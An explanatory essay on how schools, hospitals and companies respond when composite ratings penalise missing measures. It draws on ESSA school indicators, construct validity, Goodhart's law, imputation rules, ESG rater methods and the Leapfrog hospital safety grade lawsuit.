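# Manufactured measurability: how organisations respond when an unmeasured quality counts against them

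## Composite scores, missing measures and the pressure to supply them

Manufactured measurability means producing a measure mainly because somebody would penalise its absence. The phrase is not an established term. It covers behaviour that researchers on schools, hospitals, company disclosure and auditing have mostly described separately and under other names.

The setting is usually a composite metric, a single score that somebody builds by weighting and combining scores on several dimensions. A dimension is one of the qualities that the score should cover. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build such scores, recommends them for concepts that no single indicator can capture, such as competitiveness or sustainability, and cites a review that had found more than 160 of them. In the commonest form the score is a weighted sum:

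S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the score on one dimension, and each w is the weight on it. The scorer computes S, and the agent is the school, hospital or company that S describes. A blank is a dimension on which the scorer has no value for the agent, either because nobody measured it or because the agent withheld the result. Since the sum needs a value for every term, the scorer must either drop the dimension or impute the score, which means filling the blank with an assumed value. Worst-case imputation penalises the agent for the blank by assuming the lowest possible or lowest observed score.

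### A school score with one quality missing

American school ratings show how gaps in measurement arise and what fills them. The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the federal schools law of 2015, requires each state to rate its public schools every year on a set of indicators. Most are familiar, such as test results, graduation rates and the progress of pupils who are learning English. The law also adds a new requirement for at least one indicator of "school quality or student success", which must be valid, reliable, comparable and statewide. Each state chooses its own, though the law suggests some options, including student engagement and school climate. States must give the other indicators, taken together, much greater weight.

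So a state had to fill the slot, whatever data it had. Kaput (2018), in *Summaries of States’ ESSA School Quality/Student Success Measures*, counted 37 states that filled it at least partly with chronic absenteeism, the percentage of pupils who miss at least a tenth of the school days for which they are enrolled. Some version of college or career readiness was used by 36 states. In the months after the law passed, many observers had talked about assessing "grit" and character. Ujifusa (2018), in *ESSA Promised New Gauges of School Quality. Does It Deliver?*, found that no state had chosen to measure social-emotional learning, to the relief of some researchers who thought it did not belong in a formal rating. Attendance appealed partly because schools already recorded it. Samantha Batel, a policy analyst whom Ujifusa interviewed, called it "a very manageable data point".

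Chronic absence serves here as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality of interest. Some proxies are closely related to what they replace. In an OECD example, a statistician who wants the number of employees who use computers settles for the number who have access to one. Attendance is a much less direct measure of school quality. The Hamilton Project (2016), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, had nonetheless urged states to use it this way because absent pupils, whatever their reason for being away, miss the teaching, do worse on coursework and tests, and graduate less often. This is a sound argument that attendance bears on student success, but a weaker one about the quality of the school. The "or" in the statute allowed states to use one number without deciding which of the two they were measuring.

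The example fits the definition imperfectly, and the same problem will recur in later examples. The states used an existing attendance register for a second purpose rather than creating a new record. They also had motives besides compulsion, since many people wanted schools to fight absence for its own sake. The definition's phrase "mainly because somebody would penalise its absence" calls for a judgement about reasons, which are often mixed.

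### When a measure deserves its name

Whether chronic absence measures school quality is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure tracks the quality it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology. When an accepted measure of a quality already exists, researchers can check a new test simply by correlating the two. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case, in which no available measure is good enough to define the quality.

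Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but barely correlate with social class or career aims. Anxiety now looks like the better interpretation. Confidence in it comes from a web of predictions, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, rather than from any single result. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, sorts the predictions into three kinds. A measure should correlate with whatever theory links to the quality (convergent validity), stay distinct from things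 that merely resemble the quality or occur alongside it (discriminant validity), and be as stable across settings as the theory implies.

A state could test chronic absence in the same way. If the figure tracks school quality, it should move with other signs of good teaching, such as classroom observers' judgements, and should not mostly reflect local illness, poverty or bus timetables. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), discussing language data, treats validation as an empirical act rather than a definitional one, so a state cannot skip these checks by giving the column a suitable name. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that every measurement of something unobservable rests on assumptions, which the people making it should state and test before anyone uses the results. A legal deadline encourages states to produce the number before doing that work.

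*The Measurement Revolution?* points out that when the theory behind a quality is weak, a measure that fails its checks may show only that the theory is wrong. Researchers have largely settled how to validate measures of well-established concepts, but they still argue about qualities like trust or the quality of institutions. An organisation can therefore use a poor measure of a vague quality more safely, because critics will struggle to prove that it is poor. A statute requiring a measure to be "valid" does not help much unless somebody checks, and how closely the federal government checks on state school systems is in dispute. In a September 2026 report that dealt partly with chronic absence, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked the Education Department to resume fuller monitoring of whether states meet federal requirements. The department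 disagreed, according to GAO's *Education* page of open recommendations.

### Ignoring the blank or penalising it

Leaving out a dimension that is hard to measure still affects the score. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, observe that when the components make up the thing being measured, omitting one amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The score then depends only on the dimensions that have numbers, and agents who care about the score will put their effort there. The drawbacks of composite metrics listed by the OECD include bad policy that results from ignoring what is difficult to measure.

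Leaving missing measures out of a composite score also lets organisations hide poor performance by not measuring it. Values are often missing for reasons related to what they would have shown. In the OECD's example, rich households are less likely than others to report their income, and no statistical test can establish this from the incomplete data. A school that suspects its pupils are miserable has good reason not to survey them if a missing result doesn't count against it.

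Suppose the scorer penalises missing measures. A school has 70 points out of 100 on everything measured, and school climate should count for a tenth of the total (the numbers are invented). If the scorer leaves climate out, the school gets 70. If the scorer counts it as zero, the school gets 63. The school could commission a careful survey of its pupils, but that is expensive and might give a climate score of 40, for a total of 67. Or a deputy head could write a school climate policy in an afternoon. If the scorer gives the policy 90, the total is 72, which is higher than the school would get with the survey or with climate left out.

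The penalty has worked in the sense that the blank is gone, but whether outsiders know more about the school's climate depends on what filled it. The survey and the policy would both count as manufactured measures if the school produced them mainly to escape the zero, because the definition depends on motive, not quality. A manufactured measure can therefore be excellent, or it can be compliance theatre, which is activity that satisfies a requirement on paper without changing either conduct or what outsiders can know. Hospitals have faced this choice since Leapfrog began counting certain blanks as the lowest score in its safety grades. AI companies face a version of it when outsiders rate their safety frameworks, the documents that state how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models.

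Penalties for missing measures can also do good, since a great deal of useful measurement exists only because someone with power demanded it. After the Barings banking crisis of 1890, the British Chancellor, George Goschen, required the London joint stock banks to report monthly figures for publication. Some seventy years later, the economist Charles Goodhart used those reports to study the monetary history of the period. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the banks had "heavily window-dressed" them in some respects. The figures were still worth having, and he spent the better part of two years collecting and checking them before publishing a monthly series that he thought nobody would ever need to compile again.

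School attendance has a similar but shorter history. Phyllis Jordan, co-author of a study of the state plans, told the public radio station WUOT (2017) that she remembered a time when nobody really knew what chronic absenteeism meant. According to a policy brief from the advocacy group Attendance Works (2026), all states but two now publish chronic absenteeism figures on their education department's website, most of them by school, district and student group. ESSA was only partly responsible, because federal data collections had already included attendance. Only 32 states publish the rate for homeless pupils. Even so, parents and researchers can look up a number that few people had heard of a decade or so earlier, and it gives them accurate information about absence, whether or not it measures school quality.

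A measure that starts out weak can also improve. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. At first, the main reason to trust it was that its readings roughly agreed with the human sense of touch. Then different observers got the same readings from it, the melting points of a given material proved nearly constant, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expands. By then, touch was no longer the standard. The OECD hopes for a similar improvement in policy, where the spread of composite metrics might push governments to collect better data. But the thermometer improved because people who wanted to know about heat kept testing it. An agent who only wanted to remove a penalty has no such reason to continue once the scorer has accepted the first version.

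### Goodhart's law and a different kind of failure

Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy. In 1970, as an adviser at the Bank of England, Goodhart helped to show that the amount of money people in Britain wished to hold bore a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, but it held up for a narrower one. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to banks competing for deposits with higher interest rates, which the new rules allowed. He noticed that abroad, too, the least reliable measure was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He presented the law as a joke in a footnote at a conference in Australia in 1975. As Goodhart (2006)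 words it, a statistical pattern will tend to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". Most people know a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, quoted from 1997 in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The law presupposes a measure that was good to begin with. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so announces that questions will count towards the grade. Pupils start asking questions for the sake of it, and the measure decays as its link with learning breaks. Suppose instead that the teacher has noticed no such link, but the school's report card has a box for curiosity, and an empty box counts as zero. She fills it with the number of questions each pupil asked. There may never have been a link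 to break, since nobody had looked for one. Here the pressure has created a measure, which may have been weak from the start, rather than spoiling a good one.

Manheim comes close to this case in his list of the ways that metrics fail, where he remarks that superficially related data are easier to collect than the data somebody needs. Strathern comes closer. Her *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the source of the famous sentence, argues that audits of British universities were concerned less with students' education than with the institution's provision for it. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) says more bluntly that the audits appeared to test how well academics performed, but "everyone knows" that they tested how amenable academics were to audit. If so, the audits had never measured performance well, even at the start.

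A measure's decay is easier to detect than weakness that was there from the start, because an analyst can compare the old correlation with the new one, as Goodhart did with the money figures. A measure that was always weak has no earlier correlation to compare, and its scores may stay steady for years, which is easy to mistake for reliability. Manheim suggests keeping metrics secret until after the event, or choosing among them at random, so that people cannot aim at them. These methods can help only if the measure tracks the intended quality to begin with.

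A single measure can have both problems, and attendance probably does. Ujifusa's article records complaints that attendance does not show the quality of the education inside a school and that officials may be tempted to manipulate the statistics. Stricter registers would address the manipulation, but parents would learn nothing more about the teaching.

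## Rules for scoring a missing value and the incentive each creates

An organisation deciding whether to fill in a missing value compares the total score it would get with a number and without one. The score without one depends on how the scorer treats missing values, and the common rules give very different results.

Suppose a composite metric has three equally weighted dimensions, and an agent has 80 on the first, 60 on the second and no value for the third. The scorer might drop the third dimension and weight the other two at half each, which gives a total of 70. She might impute the average of the agent's peers, say 50, which gives 63.3. She might use a statistical model to predict the missing value from the agent's other scores, and a prediction of 65 would give 68.3. Or she might impute the worst case, a zero, which gives 46.7.

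An agent that scores 80 and 60 on two dimensions and reports a true value of x on the third gets (80 + 60 + x) / 3, so hiding x raises its score whenever x is lower than the value the scorer would assume instead. Dropping the dimension also assumes a value, because it gives the same score as imputing the agent's average on the other two, which here is 70.

| Rule | Value assumed for the blank | Total | True values worth hiding | Gain from a filler marked at 60 |
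|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and reweight | 70 | 70 | Below 70 | −3.3 |
| Model estimate | 65 | 68.3 | Below 65 | −1.7 |
| Peer average | 50 | 63.3 | Below 50 | +3.3 |
| Worst case | 0 | 46.7 | None | +20 |

The last column assumes that the agent, whatever its true value, can produce something the scorer will mark at 60, such as a policy document or a loosely related statistic.

Reweighting most benefits agents that score well on the other dimensions. An agent with 95 on both of the others would gain by hiding a 90. The peer average sets the same threshold for everyone, but it can drift upwards if the scorer recalculates it each year from the values that agents report. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the first year everyone reports and the average is 50. Agents below 50 then stop reporting, the average among the rest rises to 75, and agents between 50 and 75 now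 have a reason to stop too. Eventually the imputed value reflects only the best agents, but every agent that doesn't report receives it.

Worst-case imputation, which Leapfrog now applies to certain blanks in its hospital grades, removes the incentive to withhold a score but gives the largest reward for filler. If a blank counts as m and the dimension has weight w, filling it with something scored f raises the total by w(f − m). Lowering m increases the reward for an honest measurement and for a hasty policy document by the same amount, so a scorer cannot encourage only one of them by adjusting m alone. The rule also penalises agents that cannot afford to measure. An agent that would have scored 70 on the third dimension but cannot afford to measure it gets 46.7 overall instead of 70.

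### Scoring rules that remove the reason to hide

In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021), Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues worked out which decision rules give people no reason to withhold information. Their opening example is an American college that asks for at least one of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and send only the better score. The college cannot tell them apart from applicants who took only one test, perhaps because their school required that one or because the other test's dates did not suit them.

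In the example, each score is either high or low. On merit, the college wants to accept anyone with a high score on the first test, and anyone who took only the second test and scored high. It wants to reject applicants with a low first score and a high second one. But those applicants can delete the low score and look identical to the high scorers who took only the second test, so the college has to accept both groups or reject both. With the probabilities in the example, it makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both, so it turns away some good applicants who never had a first score to hide.

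Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if an agent can never improve its result by withholding entries. If f(x) = 1 means acceptance and f(x) = 0 means rejection, this requires f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every record x and every record x′ that an agent could make by deleting entries from x. Considering only truthful classifiers loses nothing, because for any other classifier there is a truthful one that gives every agent the outcome it would have got by hiding entries optimally.

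Their main theorem is that a classifier is truthful if and only if it is the maximum over a collection of simpler rules, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects any record missing one of them. Such a classifier works like a college with several entry routes, each with its own list of required scores. One route might require the first test and another might require both, and an applicant gets in if any route accepts her.

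Deleting a score can never open a route, so any collection of routes is truthful. Conversely, any truthful classifier can be written as a collection of routes, one for each set of features. Each route accepts a person who has reported every feature in its set if the original classifier would accept those features alone. Anyone the original accepts gets in through the route that uses everything she reported. Anyone who gets in through a route that uses only part of her record would also be accepted by the original, because under a truthful classifier reporting the rest cannot hurt her.

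The number of possible routes grows rapidly with the number of features, so Krishnaswamy and colleagues also adapted logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and accepts when the total is high enough. Their incentive-compatible version makes every feature value zero or positive, treats a missing feature as zero, and prevents negative weights by resetting them to zero during training. Reporting a value can therefore never lower the total. If a high value is unfavourable, as with debts on a loan application, the method can include an inverted copy of the feature or split it into ranges.

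This is worst-case imputation with the size of the penalty learned from data. If most people whose value for a feature is naturally missing deserve acceptance, a large weight on that feature would cause errors, so training tends to shrink the weight. A rater who counts blanks as zero by rule makes no such adjustment.

The experiments used credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, in samples balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. Krishnaswamy and colleagues deleted a fifth of the values at random to represent innocent blanks, then simulated applicants who knew the classifier and hid values when doing so helped them. With all features in use and sorted into ranges, ordinary logistic regression that filled blanks with typical values was between 66% and 81% accurate when applicants were honest. When they hid values strategically, accuracy fell to 72% in Australia,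 55% in Germany and 50% in both Poland and Taiwan. The incentive-compatible version was between 65% and 81% accurate whether or not applicants could hide values, and never more than three percentage points below the ordinary method with honest applicants.

Dropping the missing feature performed even worse. The nearest equivalent in the experiments fits a separate model for each combination of available features. With four features, its accuracy on the Australia dataset fell from 81% to 55% when applicants hid values strategically, while the accuracy of imputing typical values fell only from 79.6% to 79.1%. Imputation held up because the typical values counted against applicants in that dataset, so few had a reason to hide theirs. In most of the other tests, typical values counted in applicants' favour. The experiments did not involve real borrowers, who would rarely know a lender's formula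 well enough to hide values so efficiently, though a rating's published methodology makes this easier.

The model assumes that agents can withhold features but cannot invent them. This is reasonable for admission tests, since an applicant who never sat the ACT cannot give herself a score, but a company with no human rights policy can write one. The inequality f(x) ≥ f(x′) also means that adding an entry to a record never lowers the result, so such a company can always submit a manufactured value safely and will often gain by it. Preventing this requires some control over what counts as an entry, or an evidence discount, which gives less credit to a value backed by weaker evidence.

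### How sustainability raters treat silence

Investors buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and most of the information behind them comes from the companies themselves. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026), a staff paper of the International Capital Market Association, compares the methods of seven raters. Between them, the raters use nearly every rule in the worked example. ISS gives its lowest grade, D−, to an indicator without enough information, though it allows some estimates and adjusts for smaller companies. Morningstar Sustainalytics fills gaps with peer averages and adds a penalty for poor disclosure. Bloomberg sets upper and lower limits on a company's score for each issue according to the share of the data it discloses. MSCI assumes that an undisclosed policy does not exist.

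MSCI's assumption is probably often correct, because a company that has a policy can easily publish it. The assumption would be much less safe for an injury rate, because a company may lack the systems to collect the data. But a company without a policy can also easily write one just to improve its score.

S&P Global has tried two of the rules. It scores more than 13,000 companies on a questionnaire of about 100 questions. Participating companies fill it in themselves, and S&P's analysts complete it for the rest from public information. According to S&P Global's *How our approach to ESG Scores is evolving* (2023), unanswered or undisclosed questions had historically scored zero. A reader could not easily tell whether a company scored low because it performed badly or because it did not disclose, which an S&P Global brochure lists among its users' main concerns.

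From the 2023 assessment onwards, S&P replaced many of the zeros with modelled estimates. It made an exception for the more than 40% of questions that require public information to earn any points, where silence still scores nothing. The 2024 methodology from S&P Global gives the model as

s = μ + αβ + ε

where s is a company's score on a question, μ is a term for the question, α is a term for the company, β determines how strongly the company term affects that question, and ε is the error. If μ is 50 and αβ is 15, the estimate is 65, as in the worked example. A company with a high α gets a generous estimate wherever β is positive, so a generally good company can cover up an isolated failure, much as it can under reweighting.

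S&P kept some incentive for companies to answer. On the modelled questions, a company can earn extra points for making its answer public, and the estimate excludes those points. Suppose they are worth 10 and the estimate is 65. The company then gains by not answering only if its performance alone would score below 55. Without the extra points, it would gain whenever its performance scored below 65. S&P also still publishes the CSA Score, which uses no modelling and counts every missing answer as zero. Investors can compare the two scores to see how much of a company's rating comes from the model, which most composite metrics don't allow.

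The change makes the rating fairer to companies with decent practices but poor reporting, and it reduces the reward for weak filler on the modelled questions. In exchange, it puts less pressure on companies to disclose bad results. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many of the old zeros came from companies with something to hide, which the scores alone don't show.

### A separate score for what is missing

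Another option is to keep the zeros and score the amount of missing information as a separate dimension. Sahin, Bax and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar*, using Refinitiv's ratings of 483 companies in the S&P 500 and 491 in the EuroStoxx 600 between 2017 and 2019. Refinitiv scored each company in ten categories, and a zero meant the company had reported nothing in that category. On average across sectors and years, 47% of the American companies and 38% of the European ones had at least one zero. The share ranged from 11% of European utilities in 2019 to 77% of European real estate companies in 2017.

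In one of their illustrations, a fictitious company scores 63.01 on the social pillar (weight 0.294), 54.77 on governance (0.466) and zero on the environment (0.240), where it has disclosed nothing. Its total is 44.05. If the rater dropped the environment and reweighted the other two pillars, the total would be about 58.

The "missing" pillar ranks each company against others in its sector by how many categories it left blank. A company's score is the number of companies with fewer blanks, plus half the number with the same count (including itself), divided by the number of companies in the sector and multiplied by 100. If four companies have 0, 2, 3 and 3 blanks, the one with 2 gets 100 × (1 + ½) / 4 = 37.5. More blanks mean a higher score, and the pillar has a positive weight in the total, so it offsets part of what a company loses from the zeros. The reasoning is that a company that hasn't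 reported has room to improve its rating once it does.

Sahin and colleagues expect disclosure to raise a company's score in most cases, even though the missing pillar appears to reward silence. They do not let the missing pillar weigh more than any of the other three, so a company that discloses loses points on it but usually gains more on the others. The net gain can be small. For American technology companies, the missing pillar received a weight of 0.245, the same as the environmental and social pillars, so a company with bad environmental results could easily lower its score by reporting them.

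Sahin and colleagues chose the weights to make the total agree as closely as possible with value-at-risk, a measure of how large a share's losses get on its bad days. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value here means that better-rated companies had smaller losses. The missing pillar got some weight in five of the ten American sectors and six of the ten European ones. For 2019, a year not used to set the weights, tau rose from 0.229 to 0.326 for American energy companies and from 0.375 to 0.386 for European healthcare, and stayed at 0.529 for European energy. It also rose in the other eight sectors, but there neither the old rating nor the new one had a statistically significant relation to risk.

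That is modest support for the idea, and the missing pillar may not explain all of the improvement. The procedure also changed the weights on the other three pillars, and in sectors where the missing pillar got no weight, this change was usually enough to improve the fit. The energy results come from only 24 American and 17 European companies. A closer match with share price losses is also weak evidence of whether a company pollutes less or treats its workers better. The more useful part of the proposal may be the count of blanks, which a rater could publish next to the score without adding it in.

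### More data, higher ratings

If raters penalise missing data and have trouble judging disclosed data, companies that disclose more should get better ratings whatever the data show. Chen, Mussalli and von Behren (2021) looked for this effect, which they called quantity bias, in *The Unreasonable Attractiveness of More ESG Data*. They counted the ESG data points available on Bloomberg for 2,990 companies from 2013 to 2019, about 7.4 million across 654 metrics. They then compared the yearly change in each company's count with the change in its MSCI rating, which runs from 0 to 10, controlling for company size and the general growth in data over time.

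Chen and colleagues report a significant positive relationship, but an apparent misprint makes its size uncertain. The published coefficient is 0.0496, which could not be significant with the reported standard error of 0.174. The separate estimates for ten sectors run from 0.09 to 1.90, which suggests that the decimal point was misplaced and the true figure is 0.496. Since they rescaled the change in data to run from 0 to 1, the corrected figure would mean that the difference between the smallest and largest changes in the sample is associated with about half a point on MSCI's ten-point scale. All ten sector estimates are positive, but only the one for utilities is significant at the 5% level.

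They also found that companies whose data increased more saw their cost of capital fall, with a coefficient of −0.0291 and a standard error of 0.011. Publishing more may therefore benefit a company financially. By sector, the result was significant at the 5% level only for industrials and financials.

Chen and colleagues tested an innocent explanation for the pattern, that companies with good practices have more good news to publish. They sorted companies into ten groups by MSCI rating, after removing the effect of size, and compared a handful of metrics across the groups. The top group often did better than the rest, but among the other nine the metrics mostly did not improve with the rating. Independent directors made up 57% of boards in the top group and 49% in the bottom one, but the third group from the bottom had 54% and the sixth had 49%. A few metrics chosen from 654 cannot rule out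 this explanation, but they make it less likely that better practices account for the whole pattern.

Chen and colleagues favour a psychological explanation for quantity bias, that analysts presume a quiet company has something to hide. They also suggest a more mechanical one, that many metrics only record whether a company has a certain policy, so each disclosure adds another yes. MSCI's practice of treating undisclosed policies as absent would produce some quantity bias even if every analyst were fair. Bourne, Schlich and Dodsworth (2024) point out in *Made to Measure* that companies report much of their ESG information as narrative, in whatever form they like, and that a yes or no is the easiest way to turn narrative into comparable data, which is why yes-or-no metrics are common. All three work at LSEG, which sells ESG ratings.

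Raters know about the problem and have tried to score performance as well as disclosure. According to S&P Global's *How an engaged, transparent approach provides a higher quality view* (2026), new questions at first give points for supplying information, then shift towards performance as reporting matures. In the 2025 assessment, 60% of the questions collected quantitative indicators. Of these, 23% still gave points for any figure, while the other 77% also took account of the trend or a comparison with peers. A company can therefore earn points on a new question at first by reporting any figure, but its performance on that measure may be scored later.

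LSEG's current methodology (2026) uses no estimates, and a company that publishes nothing on a metric gets zero for it. On many metrics, a company earns one point for publishing any value and a second for a good one. For example, it earns a point for stating what share of its business has a certified health and safety system, and another if the share is 100%. On such metrics, publishing a bad figure never scores lower than publishing nothing, so the scoring is truthful in Krishnaswamy and colleagues' sense. LSEG also caps a company at 3 out of 5 on a theme unless it meets certain key requirements, such as equal voting rights for shareholders.

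The cap limits the score a company can get through filler, but 3 is still a respectable score, which LSEG labels "Established". A company scores 3 on the energy and resource use theme by meeting six indicators of any kind. Only two of the theme's indicators score performance against other companies, so a company could get all six points for having policies and publishing figures, however much energy it used.

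## Hospital safety grades after blanks began to count as the lowest score

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that grades hospitals on safety, used to fill in most missing survey scores with the average of similar hospitals. In autumn 2024 it began using the lowest score instead. Five Florida hospitals sued, and on 6 March Judge Donald Middlebrooks of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled in their favour. The trial brought out emails and internal figures that raters rarely publish, so his order shows in unusual detail why Leapfrog chose to penalise blanks.

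### How the grade is built

Leapfrog grades most American general hospitals from A to F twice a year. It uses up to 22 measures in two groups, each worth half the grade. Ten cover outcomes, such as infections and falls. The other twelve cover structure and process, meaning whether a hospital has the equipment, staff and routines meant to keep patients safe.

Leapfrog's data come from a voluntary hospital survey and from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes. If a hospital doesn't answer the survey, Leapfrog can usually still get the outcome data from CMS, but it has no other source for seven of the structure and process measures. Three of these cover "safe practices" such as leadership and the nursing workforce, and Leapfrog drops them for hospitals that didn't answer. For the other four, it imputes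 a score out of 100.

| Measure | Blank before autumn 2024 | Blank from autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised medication ordering | Average of similar hospitals | 15 |
| Bar-code checks when giving medicines | Average of similar hospitals | 25 |
| Hand hygiene | Average of similar hospitals | 15 |
| Physician staffing in intensive care | Lowest level | 5 |

Under both the old and new rules, Leapfrog first looked for an older score from the same hospital. It used to go back up to four rounds of grades, or five for intensive care staffing, and the new rule cut this to two. If it found no score, it now gave the hospital the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on that measure. Intensive care staffing already worked this way, so the new rule extended the penalty to three more measures.

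The imputed scores also carried extra weight. For a hospital that answers the survey, the four measures make up 24% of the grade, the safe practices 11%, and the structure and process measures from CMS 15%. When Leapfrog drops the safe practices, it scales up the remaining 39% to fill half the grade, so the four measures count for 24 × 50/39, or about 31%.

The five plaintiffs, all owned by Tenet Healthcare, had stopped answering the survey during the pandemic. They scored 370 out of a possible 400 on the four measures in 2021, when they last took part, but only 60 under the new rule. The average participating hospital scored 362 in spring 2025, and no participating hospital was at the lowest level on all four measures. Because Leapfrog took the worst score on each measure separately, it treated the plaintiffs as worse than any hospital that had answered.

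In spring 2024, under the old rule, the plaintiff hospitals received three Cs and two Ds. That autumn they received two Ds and three Fs. The text and the table in the order differ on which hospitals got the Fs.

### Why Leapfrog changed the rule

Leapfrog reasonably complained that the old rule, like any peer average, gave hospitals with below-average scores a reason to skip the survey. Middlebrooks accepted that this was an "understandable issue".

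Leapfrog also wanted more hospitals to answer. Leah Binder, its chief executive, wrote at the time that hospitals would care a great deal about getting the lowest score for a blank, which would be "a major incentive to report". Patrick Romano, a member of the expert panel that advises on the grades, wrote that if the goal was to penalise non-participants, Leapfrog should do so in a "clear and unmistakable manner". According to The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?*, the change was in line with the panel's recommendations. The District Court found that the panel had debated how to treat missing data but never voted on the change.

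Leapfrog's other defence was that hospitals decline to answer because they have something to hide. Neither Leapfrog nor its expert had analysed whether non-participation, or poor results on the CMS measures, predicted poor performance on the measures in dispute. Binder herself estimated that completing the survey took two weeks of staff time. Middlebrooks thought this burden was enough to explain why a hospital would decline, and that Leapfrog's position showed "a certain hubris".

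His evidence is stronger against the score of 60 than against Leapfrog's general suspicion. The 370 was three years old by autumn 2024 and came from the hospitals' own answers. The chief executives' testimony that their hospitals followed the recommended practices was also self-reported. The plaintiffs were getting Cs and Ds even when the old rule gave them average scores on three of the four measures.

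The two sides' experts disagreed about how much the new rule had lowered the grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the four imputed scores, spread their weight over the remaining measures, and found that the hospitals' grades were just as poor. The hospitals' expert used the average score for all seven measures missing from the survey and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks found the evidence inconclusive but thought the fall in actual grades supported the hospitals.

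He also pointed out a problem with the calculation by Leapfrog's expert. Leapfrog does not grade a hospital that is missing more than six measures. These hospitals were already missing the three safe practices, so treating the other four measures as missing, instead of imputing scores for them, would have brought the total to seven and left the hospitals without a grade.

### The ruling and Leapfrog's reply

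Middlebrooks held that the grades were deceptive and unfair under Florida's consumer protection law. They were deceptive mainly because of how Leapfrog presented the scores. It told readers that the grade reflected a hospital's safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". Its website had a question-mark symbol for hospitals that declined to report, yet showed the imputed scores on the same kind of gauge as measured ones. A footnote explained that Leapfrog had assigned the score, but a marketing professor who testified for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach it. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that describes the method.

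The practice was unfair because it used the threat of a bad grade to make hospitals take part in a voluntary survey. Leapfrog compared itself to a teacher who marks down a student for not showing her work, but Middlebrooks replied that the hospitals were like students who had never enrolled in the class.

Better labelling would have met only the first objection. The injunction goes further and bars Leapfrog from grading the five hospitals with any method that imputes values because a hospital supplied no data, weights non-participants differently, or otherwise lowers a grade for not reporting. Read literally, it also rules out the old peer averages, which had probably helped these hospitals, and the reweighting that Leapfrog's expert used. Middlebrooks acknowledged that imputation "may be a sound methodology as a general matter", but his order permits very little of it for these hospitals.

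Binder (2026), in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, called the ruling a threat to patient safety and free speech. She argued that the public has a right to hear Leapfrog's view of these hospitals, and that businesses could now use the same law against any rating they disliked. She also said the court had based its ruling on a detail unlikely to have changed the overall grades, and had ignored other evidence that the hospitals were harming patients.

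According to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026), Leapfrog argues in its appeal that the grades are opinions, which the First Amendment protects. It also argues that even if the grades count as statements of fact, the hospitals had to prove malice and did not. Large news organisations support Leapfrog, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*.

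The free speech argument and the measurement argument are partly separate. A rater may have a constitutional right to publish a grade that misleads people about what it measures. A court could also find the imputed scores sound but object to how Leapfrog displayed them.

### What the judge denied in June 2026

In June, Middlebrooks denied Leapfrog's request that he reconsider his own decision. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* could easily be read as saying that Leapfrog had lost its appeal. After the final judgment in April, Leapfrog had asked Middlebrooks to amend it or hold a new trial. While that motion was pending, it also filed a notice of appeal as a precaution, which appears with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026). On 19 May the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit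 (2026) confirmed that the appeal would take effect once Middlebrooks had ruled on the motion.

On 17 June, the judge denied Leapfrog's request to undo the safety grade ruling. Twenter (2026) reports in *Leapfrog's bid to undo safety grade ruling rejected, $10.5M fee fight deferred* that he rejected three arguments: that the grades are protected opinion, that the injunction required a finding of malice, and that it unlawfully restrains speech in advance. He also postponed a decision on the hospitals' request for $10.5 million in legal fees until the appeal is over. Leapfrog filed its opening brief on 10 September, and the appeal was still pending in November.

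### Grades without the non-participants

The injunction covers five hospitals, but Leapfrog stopped grading every hospital that had answered neither of the last two surveys. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) explains that Leapfrog does not change a national programme for individual hospitals. In May 2026, 450 hospitals received the label "Grade Not Assigned".

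Low grades became much rarer as a result. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that 16% of hospitals were ungraded and that grades shifted substantially upward from the previous round. Leapfrog had kept the same cut-off scores, so much of the shift probably came from leaving out hospitals that the lowest-score rule had marked down.

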